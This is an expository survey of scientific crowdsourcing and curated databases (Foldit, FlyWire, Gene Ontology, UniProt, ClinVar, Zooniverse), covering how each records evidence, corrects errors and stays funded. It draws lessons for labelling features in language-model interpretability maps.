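Foldit later adapted the game to small molecules, the usual ingredients of pills. In *Drugit*, Scott, Smethurst and colleagues (2025) asked players to design molecules that bind to VHL, a protein that helps cells mark other proteins for destruction. A drug that binds both VHL and a harmful protein can make the cell destroy the harmful one. The best existing VHL binders are hard to turn into pills, partly because they enter cells poorly.

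The project ran ten weekly puzzles from October 2021 to January 2022, and 160 players contributed at least one new molecule. Chemists reviewed the results after each round and adjusted the score. The first round had no penalty for molecules that mix poorly with water, and players designed far too many of them. The team added one, and the next round's molecules were in a more suitable range.

The players proposed about 6,500 molecules, which software and chemists reduced to a shortlist of 19. The chemists also changed some designs to make them possible to synthesize or to improve their expected binding. One of the 19 led to a confirmed binder. Its designer, who plays as Nicm25, has no formal training in medicinal chemistry. Six others came from an experienced medicinal chemist on the evaluation team who had played in his free time, and none of those bound. The designers' identities were hidden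 during selection, but one success is too few to compare amateurs with professionals.

The binder is an early lead rather than a drug. In one test it bound about six times more weakly than a molecule from early VHL research, although Scott and colleagues think the test underestimated its binding strength because the sample contained several mirror-image forms. Its crystal structure showed it sitting in VHL much as Nicm25 had intended.

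Most of the shortlisted molecules had not been among the best-scoring in their rounds, and Rosetta's score was only weakly related to whether a molecule bound. The game was therefore useful for producing candidates, but the team needed other methods to choose among them.

### New tasks as machines improve

In 2020 AlphaFold, a neural network from DeepMind, predicted protein structures so accurately in the CASP test that Foldit players asked on the forum whether they should stop folding proteins. Foldit added AlphaFold to the game the following year. Players could upload a design and see the shape AlphaFold predicted for its sequence, along with AlphaFold's confidence in that prediction.

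This gave Foldit another way to evaluate designs. The staff tried it on 148 designs already tested in the laboratory, of which 56 had succeeded. bkoep reports that rejecting every design with a confidence below 80% would have kept 50 of the successes and raised the success rate from 38% to over 60%. The staff recommended the 80% threshold after seeing these results, so it might work less well on new designs.

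Foldit left AlphaFold's confidence out of the score but told players to aim for 80% or more. It then added a display of the regions of a design that conflict with AlphaFold's prediction. In *The Neural Net Objective*, bkoep describes a trial on 4,000 earlier designs in which the team changed amino acids only in those regions. The share of designs with confidence above 80% rose from 17% to 44%. But the more people adjust designs to raise AlphaFold's confidence, the less useful it is as an independent check. The relation the staff found in the 148 designs might not hold for designs altered this way, and only laboratory tests could show whether it does.

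Susan Kleinfelter, a player and one of the five named authors in 2019, had found that this kind of comparison could locate faults in a design. She did the work as a student researcher at the university's Institute for Protein Design. When asked whether Kleinfelter would be a co-author of any resulting paper, bkoep said she would, because she had planned and carried out the analysis.

In the same discussion, bkoep said that Foldit had not recently run puzzles for simple single-chain proteins because players had already shown they could design them. The project prioritized proteins that bind to medically important targets. By spring 2026, players were working on small molecules for LRH-1, a protein involved in metabolism and some cancers, in Foldit's *2745* (2026). Players also continued to repair published structures, in a series that had reached its 164th puzzle.

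## FlyWire: a shared wiring map of a fly's brain

FlyWire's contributors correct a machine's tracing of the nerve cells in a fruit fly's brain, working together in one shared copy rather than voting or competing for a score. Their map is the closest scientific counterpart to a map of model internals, because it covers a whole network, names the parts and records which parts connect to which. Neuroscientists call such a map a connectome. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) presents the first connectome of an adult fly's whole brain, with 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses, the contacts through which one neuron passes signals to another.

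### From images to neurons

The raw material is a stack of electron microscope images of thin slices through the brain of one seven-day-old female fly. Another group released these images in 2018. *FlyWire* (Dorkenwald, McKellar and colleagues, 2020) describes how a team at Princeton lined up the slices more accurately and used a neural network to find the boundaries between cells. The software divided the images into small blobs, each of which it rated very likely to lie within a single cell. It then linked neighbouring blobs that seemed to belong to the same cell, so a neuron on the map is a set of linked blobs.

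The software sometimes breaks one neuron into pieces or joins two neurons into one. To repair a break, a proofreader clicks on two pieces and the system links them. To separate two neurons, the proofreader marks points on each, and the system removes the set of links with the lowest total strength that will separate the points. Suppose the two neurons touch in two places, with link strengths of 0.2 and 0.3, and every link inside each neuron has a strength of 0.9. Cutting both contacts removes 0.5, while any cut through a neuron would remove at least 0.9, so the system cuts at the contacts.

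Everyone sees each correction within seconds. The database records who made it and when, and anyone can view a neuron as it was on an earlier date, like an old version of a Wikipedia article. When proofreaders mark a neuron as complete, the system stores its current state. If someone later changes the neuron substantially without marking it complete again, the system can flag it for review.

Scientists also need a version that doesn't change while they analyse it, so FlyWire publishes numbered releases. Release 630 has 127,978 neurons, with the visual areas about 80% complete, according to *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila*. Release 783 has 139,255 neurons and includes proofreading up to 30 September 2023.

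### Laboratories, paid staff and volunteers

Release 783 took 3,013,513 edits. Dorkenwald and colleagues estimate from timed samples that an edit took 79 seconds on average, which adds up to about 33 person-years of 2,000 hours each. Each neuron took an average of 22 edits and a little under half an hour. An earlier map called the hemibrain, which covers roughly half of another female fly's brain, took paid workers 50 person-years.

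In the first phase, fly laboratories did much of the proofreading, mostly on neurons they were studying. Their findings depended on the result, so they had good reason to be careful, but they would have left gaps wherever no laboratory was interested. Professional teams at Princeton and Cambridge then proofread most of the map. These teams included staff from the companies SixEleven in the Philippines and Ariadne in Switzerland. They first worked through every piece in the central brain that contained a cell nucleus, then the remaining pieces in order of synapse count.

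The volunteers came from EyeWire, an online game in which players trace neurons from a mouse's retina and a zebrafish's hindbrain. FlyWire invited EyeWire's top 100 players in April 2022. A year later, FlyWire (2023) reported that 17 of these "Flyers" had gained access to the real data, proofread 16,316 neurons and annotated 21,151. The number of proofread neurons equals about 12% of the neurons in release 783, but several people often worked on the same neuron, so this percentage doesn't measure the volunteers' share of the work.

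The Flyers averaged nearly a thousand proofread neurons each. FlyWire invited only people who had already proved themselves in a game, while Zooniverse projects admit everyone but depend heavily on their busiest volunteers. FlyWire reports proofreading as many neurons in four months as EyeWire had completed in ten years. Better automatic tracing and the choice of experienced players probably explain much of this. One Flyer, Krzysztof Kruk, also wrote popular add-ons for the software and is a named author of the 2024 paper.

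FlyWire's principles state that "Anyone is permitted to edit anything", but this applies only to people the project has admitted. Newcomers complete a tutorial and practise in the Sandbox, a full copy of the data where mistakes do no harm. A coordinator then tests them before they can edit the real map. Professional proofreaders also practised on more than 200 cells on average, and the team compared their work with tracings known to be correct. Space Warps used test images for the same purpose, but showed them to volunteers during the work rather than before it began.

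### What a second look can find

The team measured accuracy by having people recheck neurons. In an early trial, three people in turn proofread each of 183 neurons. The first person typically made eight large corrections, the second made one, and the third made none.

For the finished map, Dorkenwald and colleagues had expert proofreaders review 826 randomly chosen neurons from the central brain. They mixed these with 3,106 pieces chosen for other reasons, such as large changes since someone had marked them complete, and did not tell the reviewers which were which. They then compared each random neuron before and after the review:

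F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the original tracing that the reviewers kept, and recall is the share of the reviewed neuron that the original already contained. The average F1 score was 99.2% by volume.

This is good evidence that few large pieces were missing or misplaced, but it doesn't mean that 99% of the connections are there. A fly neuron has thick branches and many thin twigs, and most of the synapses where it receives signals are on the twigs. Proofreaders concentrated on the thick branches and added twigs only when they happened to find them or needed them, so only 44.7% of the receiving ends of synapses belong to a proofread neuron. Raising that to just 50% would mean proofreading more than 700,000 more fragments. The missing twigs would barely affect the 99% figure, because they take up little volume and reviewers working to the same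 standard would have had little reason to add them.

Many pairs of neurons share several synapses, which partly makes up for this. If the map includes each synapse with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that it includes at least one of n synapses is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Dorkenwald and colleagues (2020) estimated p at 44.6%, which gives an 83% chance of detecting at least one synapse in a connection that has three, and a 99.7% chance in one that has ten. But the 2024 analyses count a connection only if the map shows at least five synapses, because the detection software also reports some synapses that don't exist. With the same p, a connection with ten real synapses would pass that threshold only about half the time. Synapses on the same twig also go missing together, so it is optimistic to assume that each is missed independently.

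Several project members noticed that the asymmetric body, a structure nearly always larger on a fly's right side, was larger on the apparent left. Comparison with other pictures of the same slices confirmed that the original microscopy had mirrored the whole brain. Rechecking neurons one by one could not have revealed this error either, since every neuron could be traced perfectly and still be on the wrong side. The team corrected the left and right labels but kept the images mirrored, because too much later work depended on them.

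### How neurons get their names

Members can attach any number of free-text names to a neuron. One might call it a descending neuron, another might identify it as the giant fibre, and a third might add synonyms and references. By the 2024 paper, members had contributed 133,700 annotations for 114,209 neurons. Members' own names are visible, so people who disagree can contact each other, and the community tries to resolve conflicts through discussion.

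This system collected a lot of knowledge but could not give each neuron one agreed name. Schlegel, Yin and colleagues (2024) explain in *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila* that users could add annotations but not correct or delete existing ones. They therefore built a separate table that curators could edit, with fixed lists of permitted values for some columns. One column gives the matching cell type from the hemibrain, and another gives types from elsewhere or corrections to the hemibrain's types. If the two differ, the correction takes precedence, but users can still see the older name.

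Proofreading could also move a name to the wrong neuron. The curators tied each name to a point in the brain, and a script checked every half hour which neuron contained that point. Sometimes the software had joined a cell body to another neuron's branches. If the point was in the cell body, correcting the tracing could leave the name with the wrong branches until somebody noticed, so the curators preferred points on a thick branch. Feature labels can similarly end up on the wrong features when a project replaces an SAE but keeps the old numbering.

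### Testing cell types in a second brain

Most of the names refer to cell types, groups of neurons with similar shapes and connections. The hemibrain team had proposed thousands of new types from one side of one fly's brain. Schlegel and colleagues treated 5,235 hemibrain types as predictions and looked for each of them in FlyWire:

| Result in the second brain | Cell types | Share |
|---|---|---|
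| Clearly found | 2,920 | 56% |
| Found after merging or splitting types | 664 | 13% |
| Not reliably found | 1,651 | 32% |

The failures are surprising because an estimated 99% of individual hemibrain neurons have a close lookalike in FlyWire. Some neurons were hard to match because they extended beyond the part of the brain that the hemibrain covers. More often, the types had no clear boundaries. Type A might resemble B, B resemble C and C resemble D, although A and D look different. The hemibrain team had split doubtful groups, assuming that others could easily merge them later. But when Schlegel and colleagues re-sorted one large set of neurons, they had to regroup neurons across the old boundaries to form a third of the types.

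They therefore propose defining a type as a group of neurons that each have closer matches in a second fly's brain than anywhere in their own. In practice, they look for the smallest clusters with roughly equal numbers of neurons from each side of FlyWire and from the hemibrain.

The final catalogue has 8,453 types, of which 3,643 come from the hemibrain and passed this kind of comparison. Another 4,581 are new, mostly from regions the hemibrain doesn't cover, so many of them are based only on a comparison between the two sides of one brain. When Schlegel and colleagues added the hemibrain to the comparison for a sample of new types, 70% held up, some of them after a simple merge or split.

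Two sides of the same brain are not fully independent evidence. One type of neuron involved in learning about smells is almost twice as common on each side of the FlyWire brain as in the hemibrain. A researcher who compared only FlyWire's left and right sides would have concluded that the higher number was normal for flies.

Connections varied more between the two maps than cell types did. Only 53% of the hemibrain's connections between matched types also appeared in FlyWire. A connection with a single synapse in the hemibrain had a 42% chance of appearing on a given side of the FlyWire brain, while connections with more than ten synapses reappeared over 90% of the time. These strong connections are only 16% of the total but contain about 79% of the synapses. Some of the differences come from errors in the maps rather than differences between the flies.

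### Using other people's corrections

Laboratories compete to publish first, so they have a reason to keep half-finished maps to themselves. An older community working from the same images chose its members so that no two laboratories would study the same circuit. FlyWire instead let any fly laboratory apply and showed members all corrections immediately, but restricted what they could publish.

Under the 2023 version of FlyWire's principles, anyone who wants to use an unpublished neuron in a paper or talk needs the agreement of every laboratory that identified it, made more than 10% of its edits or judged it complete. These laboratories can request co-authorship or an acknowledgement, and silence for a month may count as consent. If one of them tries to block publication, the researcher can appeal to an advisory board. Once somebody has published the neuron, others can use that version freely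 as long as they cite it.

These rules depend on the edit history, which shows who did what. The rules protect laboratories more than individuals, but FlyWire also promised to name volunteers with at least 100 edits or 10 annotations as co-authors in its consortium. These totals are easy to check, but a difficult correction counts the same as a trivial one. Fish1, a zebrafish brain project, also keeps a public record of edits, but in its *Open Access Policy* it only asks researchers to credit significant proofreading and does not require them to seek consent.

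### Mouse brains and automatic proofreading

Researchers have also used FlyWire's methods to map other brains. *CAVE*, a 2025 paper on the software behind the shared map, reports more than four million edits by over 500 people across five datasets. It also reports that correcting an automatic tracing is 10 to 100 times faster than tracing by hand.

Even this is too slow for a whole mouse brain, which has about 100 million neurons. At FlyWire's average time per neuron, proofreading them would take about 24,000 person-years, and mouse neurons may well take longer. In *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, a 2025 study of a cubic millimetre of brain, programs made some of the corrections, including splitting wrongly joined neurons, but people still did extensive proofreading.

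Newer maps can also improve old ones. FlyWire's annotation files include many names added or extended in 2025 after a comparison with the nervous system of a male fly. The project keeps the earlier versions, so readers can still find the names a particular paper used.

### A physical answer

Whether two pieces of a traced neuron belonged to the same cell is a question of fact. Proofreaders who disagree can follow the cell's membrane from slice to slice or compare its shape with light microscope pictures of the same kind of neuron in other flies. Researchers studying a language model have nothing like a membrane to show where one feature ends and another begins, and a second training run on the same model can produce different features.

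In other ways a language model is easier to study. Its developers know the exact strength of every connection and can run it as often as they like, whereas FlyWire's images come from a dead fly and more than half of the receiving contacts on its map lead to unattached fragments. But knowing the connections doesn't provide labels for the model's features. A feature label is more like a cell type than a tracing of a cell, and a third of the hemibrain's cell types did not recur reliably, even though specialists had defined them from real cells.

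## Gene Ontology, UniProt and ClinVar: labels that state their evidence

Biology's open databases label far more genes and proteins than anyone can test. Laboratories can examine at most a few thousand at a time, as Schnoes, Brown and colleagues (2009) point out in *Annotation Error in Public Databases*, while the databases hold millions of sequences. Many labels therefore rest only on comparisons between sequences, and the better databases record the evidence for each label. Gene Ontology does this for gene functions and UniProt for proteins. ClinVar collects opinions on whether variants (differences in people's DNA) cause disease.

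### Three kinds of evidence for one gene

Gene Ontology has a set of standard terms for what genes do, and annotations that link genes to those terms. *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026* (Aleksander, Balhoff and colleagues, 2025) reports 39,906 terms. Some describe what a gene's product does, others where in the cell it is, and others the larger process it contributes to. Curators choose from this list instead of inventing names, so two curators who agree will usually pick the same term.

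Each annotation also has a reference to its source and an evidence code, a short abbreviation for the type of evidence. The human gene BLVRB can serve as an example. Biologists knew that its enzyme helps break down heme, the iron compound that makes blood red, in the fetal liver. A recent study found that it also attaches nitric oxide to certain proteins, including the insulin receptor, and so inhibits insulin signals, as Bateman, Martin and colleagues (2024) recount in *UniProt*. Labels for a gene like this could arise in three ways:

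| How the label arises | Evidence code | Does a person review it? |
|---|---|---|
| A curator reads a paper whose authors measured the enzyme's activity | IDA, inferred from direct assay | Yes |
| A curator compares the gene with a similar one that researchers have studied, and infers the same function | ISS, inferred from sequence or structural similarity | Yes |
| A program matches the sequence to a family of proteins and assigns the family's function | IEA, electronic annotation | No |

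According to Gene Ontology's *Guide to GO evidence codes*, the methods behind IEA labels usually go through some quality checks, but users generally can't trace these labels back to an experiment. *The Arabidopsis Information Resource in 2024* notes that they also tend to use more general terms.

Experimental evidence codes are not always more reliable than inferred ones. *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2023* warns that some experiments only suggest a function. For example, if cells stop dividing when a gene is disabled, the gene might control division or might just supply something that dividing cells need. Other experiments cover many genes at once, and neither the experimenters nor a curator reviews each result. By contrast, experts review some inferred labels twice, first when they record the original experiments and again when they extend the results to related genes. Users therefore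 need to know both the type of evidence and how closely anyone has reviewed it.

Researchers can use the codes to choose their own standard of evidence. The recommended setting in *ScGOclust*, a 2025 tool for comparing the cell types of distantly related species, excludes electronic annotations, and a stricter setting also excludes most other inferences.

They also help prevent circular tests. *How far can you borrow?* (2026) examines what happens when biologists copy gene labels from a well-studied species to a little-studied one. It checked the copies only against experimental labels, since many electronic labels are themselves copies. But copying only experimental labels doesn't always work. Only 30 of the 111 reference species had enough of them to copy from. Even for those 30, leaving out the other labels lowered the average similarity between the copies and the little-studied species'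 experimental labels from 0.68 to 0.42, because too few labels remained.

### Reviewed and unreviewed proteins

UniProt keeps its protein entries in two sections, Swiss-Prot and TrEMBL. Curators read papers and check every Swiss-Prot entry, while programs write the TrEMBL entries. In January 2026, UniProt (2026) listed 574,627 reviewed entries and 202,556,314 unreviewed ones, so a person had checked about one in 350.

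A reviewed entry may still contain predictions if a curator has evaluated them. In the November release of UniProt (2026), only 21% of reviewed entries had direct evidence that the protein exists, and for 67% UniProt inferred its existence from similar proteins. These figures cover only existence, not function, but they show that the information in a reviewed entry may not have been tested in a laboratory. So UniProt also gives a source for each piece of information within an entry. *Exploring protein glycosylation across GlyGen, UniProtKB, and related knowledgebases for data integration* explains that users can trace a statement to a publication, to a rule for transferring labels, or to the algorithm that produced it.

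Recording the rule is important because one bad rule could mislabel thousands of proteins. Bateman and colleagues report that a single update to one of UniProt's automatic systems created 9,141 rules and nearly 120 million predictions, or about 13,000 per rule. If each prediction is linked to its rule, curators who discover a bad rule can find all the affected entries and correct them together.

### How wrong labels spread

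Schnoes and colleagues measured how often labels were wrong in Swiss-Prot, TrEMBL, GenBank NR and KEGG. GenBank NR is a large archive of sequences with the labels their submitters gave them, and KEGG links proteins to chemical pathways in the cell. The team examined 7,255 sequences that the databases assigned to 37 well-studied enzyme families. The families belonged to six superfamilies, which are larger groups of related enzymes that share some chemistry but carry out different reactions.

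Every sequence had to pass four tests. It had to resemble the right superfamily and then the right family. It also needed the amino acids that the reaction depends on, and a high enough score against a statistical model of the family. The team counted the label as wrong if the sequence failed any of these tests. Average error rates varied widely, as three of the superfamilies show:

| Superfamily | GenBank NR | TrEMBL | KEGG |
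|---|---|---|---|
| Terpene cyclase | 5% | 8% | 3% |
| Crotonase | 12% | 32% | 46% |
| Enolase | 24% | 22% | 22% |

In the worst superfamily, haloacid dehalogenase, the average error rate was over 60%. Swiss-Prot had almost no errors in four of the six superfamilies, although a few of its families had high error rates. Other researchers later characterized 27 of the sequences in experiments, and 26 of the team's judgments proved correct, so the tests seem reliable. But the rates don't apply to the databases as a whole, because the team had chosen superfamilies in which similar enzymes do different things, which makes them harder than usual to label.

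In GenBank NR, 85% of the wrong labels were too specific. The evidence typically showed which superfamily an enzyme belonged to, but the label named a particular reaction. Schnoes and colleagues recommend labelling a protein only as precisely as the evidence allows, though they acknowledge this would make many labels less informative.

Copying can multiply such errors. A laboratory that sequences a new gene often copies the label of the most similar labelled sequence, and the next laboratory may then copy from the copy. One sequence was labelled "mandelate racemase" but fitted a different family, fuconate dehydratase. Eleven other extremely similar sequences in GenBank NR had the same wrong label. All twelve labels probably go back to one mistake, even though they look like strong agreement. The team could not confirm this because GenBank NR didn't record where the labels had come from. In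 the 37 families, almost none of the sequences submitted in 1993 had wrong labels, compared with about 40% of those submitted in 2005.

Labels can also lose a qualification when someone copies them. Some proteins had the label "mandelate racemase/muconate lactonizing enzyme", which sounds like an enzyme with two functions, but no such enzyme exists in that superfamily. The phrase was the title of a broad group in Pfam, a database of protein families, and the databases that applied this label had not named Pfam as the source.

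Software can misread a vague label in a similar way. Biologists number enzymes with a four-part code and leave the last parts blank if they don't know the exact reaction. *ENZYMAP* cites a study of 135 *E. coli* genes with incomplete codes, which found that KEGG had assigned 58 of them to the wrong reactions.

Most of these errors persist. When Schnoes and colleagues later rechecked 111 of the wrong labels in GenBank NR, 96% were unchanged and submitters had corrected only three. The archive's job is to preserve what people submitted, so its staff usually can't correct a label. Curated databases can also miss corrections. One soybean protein had a wrong label in both GenBank NR and Swiss-Prot, although a published experiment had already shown its real function.

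*Experimental and computational investigation of enzyme functional annotations uncovers misannotation*, a laboratory study from 2021, found even more errors in one enzyme class. It tested 122 representative sequences, and some had different activities from the ones on their labels. The study then extrapolated from these tests by comparing sequences, and estimated that at least 78% of the class may have wrong labels. Other classes may have fewer errors, but the study shows that the problem did not end with the 2005 data.

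### Laboratories that disagree

By July 2026, ClinVar held 6.9 million submissions about 4.5 million genetic variants, from 3,441 laboratories, clinics and other contributors. For inherited diseases, contributors mostly classify variants on a five-step scale: benign, likely benign, uncertain significance, likely pathogenic and pathogenic (disease-causing). ClinVar invites anyone who disagrees with a classification to submit another one with evidence, so that the conflict is visible and outside experts can examine it. ClinVar's staff do not correct the classifications.

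ClinVar displays up to four gold stars to show how much review a classification has had:

| Stars | What earns them |
|---|---|
| 4 | The classification comes from a practice guideline |
| 3 | An expert panel reviewed the variant |
| 2 | Several submitters agree, and they supplied their criteria along with evidence or a public contact |
| 1 | One submitter supplied these things, or several did but disagree |
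| 0 | Nobody supplied them, or nobody classified the variant |

Suppose three laboratories submit criteria and evidence for a variant. Two classify it as pathogenic and the third classifies its significance as uncertain. ClinVar reports conflicting classifications rather than adopting the majority classification, lists two submissions for pathogenic and one for uncertain significance, and gives one star. A fourth opinion without criteria would not affect the result. If an expert panel then decides that the variant is likely benign, this becomes the main classification, with three stars, but readers can still see what each laboratory submitted.

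The stars reflect review and agreement rather than accuracy. Two laboratories that rely on the same mistaken paper could earn two stars. One star can mean either that nobody has challenged an opinion or that somebody has, so a reader also has to check the accompanying text. *Assessment of Interlaboratory Variation in the Interpretation of Genomic Test Results* (2020) studied epilepsy variants and found that 72% came from only one laboratory. Of the rest, 3.2% had a conflict serious enough to matter for patients. For most variants, the lack of a conflict is therefore weak evidence that the classification is right.

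Submitters can also make mistakes that ClinVar's comparison does not detect. *The Spectrum of Genetic Causes of Familial Hypercholesterolemia Phenotype* (2026) reviews 10,810 variants in three cholesterol genes, and 1,236 of them (11%) had conflicting classifications. In one of these genes, APOB, submitters had wrongly linked over 60% of variants to both high and low cholesterol. If two laboratories both make this mistake, they may still agree that a variant is pathogenic.

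Showing conflicts leads laboratories to resolve some of them. Harrison, Dolinsky and colleagues describe one such effort in *Clinical laboratories collaborate to resolve differences in variant interpretations submitted to ClinVar*. The participating laboratories had 6,169 variants in common and initially disagreed about 724. They reassessed 242 of these and resolved 211, which raised their overall agreement from 88.3% to 91.7%. Agreement doesn't prove accuracy, but the laboratories reached it by applying current criteria and sharing internal data rather than by voting.

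*Rapid communication of efforts to resolve differences or update variant interpretations* (Rehm, 2018) explains why this helps. Laboratories often have useful evidence from patients that they can't easily publish because the patients haven't consented. When a laboratory sees a conflict, it knows that another may have different evidence, and the two can exchange details. Other users don't have that option, and *Consistency of BRCA1 and BRCA2 Variant Classifications Among Clinical Diagnostic Laboratories* (2017) found that only two of the laboratories it studied gave the evidence for specific variants in their ClinVar submissions. It also advises users to check dates, because new research can make a classification obsolete.

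### Help from researchers and students

Databases have also tried to get labels from people outside their staff. Rfam, a database of RNA families, and Gene Wiki, a project on human genes, use Wikipedia articles that anyone can edit. PomBase, the database for fission yeast, asks researchers to annotate their own papers.

UniProt invites researchers to submit papers and annotations through a form, and a curator checks each submission before it appears. Contributors give their ORCID, a researcher ID, so readers can see who they are. Bateman and colleagues report 3,967 submissions by mid-2024, which added information from 1,744 papers to 3,504 proteins. These contributions are useful but few next to the 314,855 references that UniProt's curators have used for the reviewed section. UniProt now plans to find relevant papers automatically and ask their authors for help, instead of waiting for volunteers.

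Students contribute to Gene Ontology through CACAO, an annotation competition run by Texas A&M University and other institutions. CACAO's *Evidence codes* lets them use only some of the experimental and computational codes. They can't use the code for an author's statement, for example, so they have to identify an experiment or a computation that supports the label. Other projects could limit beginners to evidence that a reviewer can easily check.

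### Well-studied proteins get more attention

Neither curators nor outside contributors can add experimental labels for genes that nobody has studied. Swiss-Prot covers 14,947 species, but twenty of them account for 21% of its entries, and 6,083 have one entry each. Gene Ontology's coverage is also uneven. Its curators use evolutionary trees to extend experimental results to related genes. Aleksander and colleagues report that an average of 78% of protein-coding genes in vertebrates have at least one reviewed label of this kind, compared with 43% in plants and 35% in archaea, a group of single-celled organisms.

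Even in humans, experiments on the genes themselves cover only about 68% of protein-coding genes. Evolutionary modelling raises coverage to 84%, but many of the added labels are still predictions. *A compendium of human gene functions derived from evolutionary modelling* (2025) identifies the labels that rest only on evidence from related genes and so still need a direct experiment.

This attention bias also makes accuracy harder to compare. Schnoes and colleagues acknowledge that Swiss-Prot contains a disproportionate number of well-studied proteins, and that this contributes to its quality. Its low error rate therefore reflects proteins that are easier to annotate as well as careful curators, and the same curators might make more mistakes on obscure proteins.

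UniProt's recent reorganization may increase the imbalance. UniProt has been removing unreviewed entries from its main database to reduce near-duplicates, such as proteins from many strains of one bacterium. Al-Fatlawi and Schroeder (2026), in *UniProt data pruning and the growing invisibility of the dark proteome*, found that UniProt had removed about 126 million entries in 2025 and marked another 59 million for removal. When older removals are included, the main database keeps 63% of entries from animals, plants and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus, but only 23% of those from archaea and 12.5% of those from viruses.

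The sequences remain in an archive, and fewer duplicates make searches faster and easier to interpret. But people who search only the main database may miss unusual proteins. Al-Fatlawi and Schroeder examined 49,674 families, domains and similar groups and found that 1,351 would lose more than 90% of their members from the main database.

### Language models as curators

Gene Ontology has tested whether language models can help write definitions for new terms. According to Aleksander and colleagues, some definitions were plausible but subtly wrong, and only the more expert curators noticed the errors. A project that gives machine-written labels to beginners for checking could therefore end up with many wrong labels marked as reviewed. Gene Ontology has since introduced an AI agent that researches terms and uses separate software to validate changes. It was still evaluating the agent in late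 2025.

UniProt has begun piloting language models that summarize papers, and is measuring how many of the models' statements are correct and how many relevant facts they miss. It is also considering having models draft annotations for the papers' authors to review.

UniProt uses ProtNLM, a Google language model that generates descriptions of proteins from their sequences. By mid-2024 the model had named more than 28 million proteins that UniProt had previously called "uncharacterized". Bateman and colleagues call the model accurate, but they had less success with a public contest to predict where proteins bind metals, where every entry produced many false positives.

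Gene Ontology works with CAFA, a recurring contest to predict protein functions, but keeps the predictions out of its database because they are not yet precise enough. UniProt can be more permissive because it has a separate section for unreviewed entries. Even so, a user who sees a name in place of "uncharacterized" may assume that somebody has studied the protein.

Databases can also become training material for the models that might later help curate them. rBio, a language model for biology, was trained with rewards for answers that agreed with Gene Ontology, so agreement with Gene Ontology is no longer an independent test of that model.

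### Evidence codes for features

A map of model internals could adopt evidence codes quite easily. These are some it might use:

| Possible code | What somebody did |
|---|---|
| Intervention | Amplified or suppressed the feature and measured how the model's behaviour changed |
| Prediction test | Used the label to predict where the feature would be active in new texts |
| Human reading | Wrote the label after reading example texts |
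| Machine reading | Had a language model write the label from example texts |
| Transfer | Copied the label from a similar feature in another SAE |

A label could have several evidence codes, and a separate field could record who had reviewed it. For the Golden Gate Bridge feature, for example, "intervention" would be evidence of what the feature does, but not of which texts activate it. Gene Ontology uses different terms for a gene product's action and its location. A map could similarly give each feature one label for what activates it and another for its effect, each with its own evidence.

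Copying labels from one SAE to another needs particular care. A project that trains a new SAE could save money by giving each feature the label of the most similar old one, but wrong enzyme labels spread in this way. Schnoes and colleagues concluded that no single similarity threshold is safe for every enzyme family. A map that allowed copying would need to record the source feature and the degree of similarity, so that a correction to the original label could also be applied to its copies.

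Reviewed and unreviewed labels should also be separate, because an auditor would use them differently. An auditor looking for features related to deception should search both sets, since an important feature may have only a machine-written label. But they should check a feature with an unreviewed label directly before relying on it in a report. The map would also need another way to search for features without good labels, for example by the texts that activate them.

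ClinVar's handling of conflicts is the hardest practice to copy. Its software can detect disagreements because submitters choose from a fixed scale, but feature labels are free text. "Bridges" and "San Francisco landmarks" might be conflicting labels for one feature, or each might describe part of it. A project could test this by using each label to predict where the feature is active in the same new texts, including some about bridges elsewhere and some about other San Francisco landmarks. Where the predictions differ, the feature's activity would show which label fits better. Anyone can run this test if the model is public, whereas laboratories that submit to ClinVar often have to ask each other for private evidence.

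## Zooniverse, TAIR, FlyBase and CASP: what happens when a grant ends

Evidence codes and reviewed labels require curators, and curators need salaries for as long as a database is in use. In biology, most of that money comes from research grants that last a few years.

### How long databases last

In a 2015 study, Attwood and colleagues looked at what had happened to 326 biological databases over 18 years. More than 60% were dead, and another 14% still existed but no longer received updates. At most about 85 were still being maintained. *Beyond blast*, a guide to online tools for microbiologists, explains that "dead" meant that the server did not respond or a major function such as search did not work.

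If a fraction p of databases dies each year, the share still alive after 18 years is

(1 − p)¹⁸

For this to equal 40%, p has to be about 5%. At that rate, nearly a quarter of databases would die within five years. The real rate probably varied, but this gives an idea of the risk over a typical grant.

Most of the surviving databases were important to their institution's main work and had core support from it. This doesn't prove that such support keeps databases running, because institutions may choose to support the ones most likely to last anyway.

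Imker (2018), in *25 Years of Molecular Biology Databases*, examined a larger sample of 1,727 databases described in one journal between 1991 and 2016. Of the 53 that began before or alongside the web, 40 moved onto it, and 18 of those still worked in December 2016. Imker tested the addresses by hand because some defunct databases still returned a normal page. A few addresses now led to an unrelated shop, which a program that checks only for broken links would have counted as a working database.

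Some database closures do little harm because another database holds the same information. But *Databases of ligand-binding pockets and protein-ligand interactions* reports that 26 of 79 databases in its field were completely unavailable, and that in many cases the curated information was lost.

Even the best-known databases often depend on one country for funding. The Global Biodata Coalition, which works on funding for such databases, has designated 52 of them as core resources for the life sciences. According to the coalition's *Safeguarding Global Biodata Resources in a Challenging Funding Landscape*, 32 of these receive money from US federal agencies, which are the primary or a critical source of funding for 26.

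### Zooniverse and the cost of upkeep

Zooniverse is free for research teams, so someone else has to pay its engineers. When the US government proposed halving the budgets of NASA and the National Science Foundation (NSF), Zooniverse published a list of what federal grants had paid for. An NSF grant in 2009 helped it explore machine learning, and another paid for a Galaxy Zoo exhibit at the Adler Planetarium in Chicago. Other agencies paid for tools to transcribe documents and display three-dimensional images.

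Nearly everything on the list was new when the grant began. A platform with three million volunteers also needs people to repair software and answer questions, but a proposal to keep an existing website working is harder to present as research. Zooniverse says money for core maintenance is "notoriously difficult to secure." Its NASA grant is an exception because it covers maintenance as well as help for more than two dozen NASA research teams. When the partnership began, the Adler Planetarium announced that NASA had pledged two years of support.

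The University of Minnesota, which helps run the platform, also has a longer NSF award, *Building the Twenty-first Century Citizen Science Framework*, dated 1 October 2025 to 30 September 2029.

The NSF's own budget is less certain. NISO's *April Brings Funding Cut Proposals, Board Firings to the National Science Foundation* (2026) reports that the White House proposed cutting it by more than 50% for 2027 and dismissed all 22 members of the agency's advisory board. A draft from the House of Representatives would have cut it by 20%. A smaller budget would not necessarily end existing awards, but it would leave less money for Zooniverse's next application. Approved money can also arrive late. Riddle (2026) reports that advocacy groups complained that funds Congress had approved for the National Institutes of Health (NIH) were slow to reach researchers.

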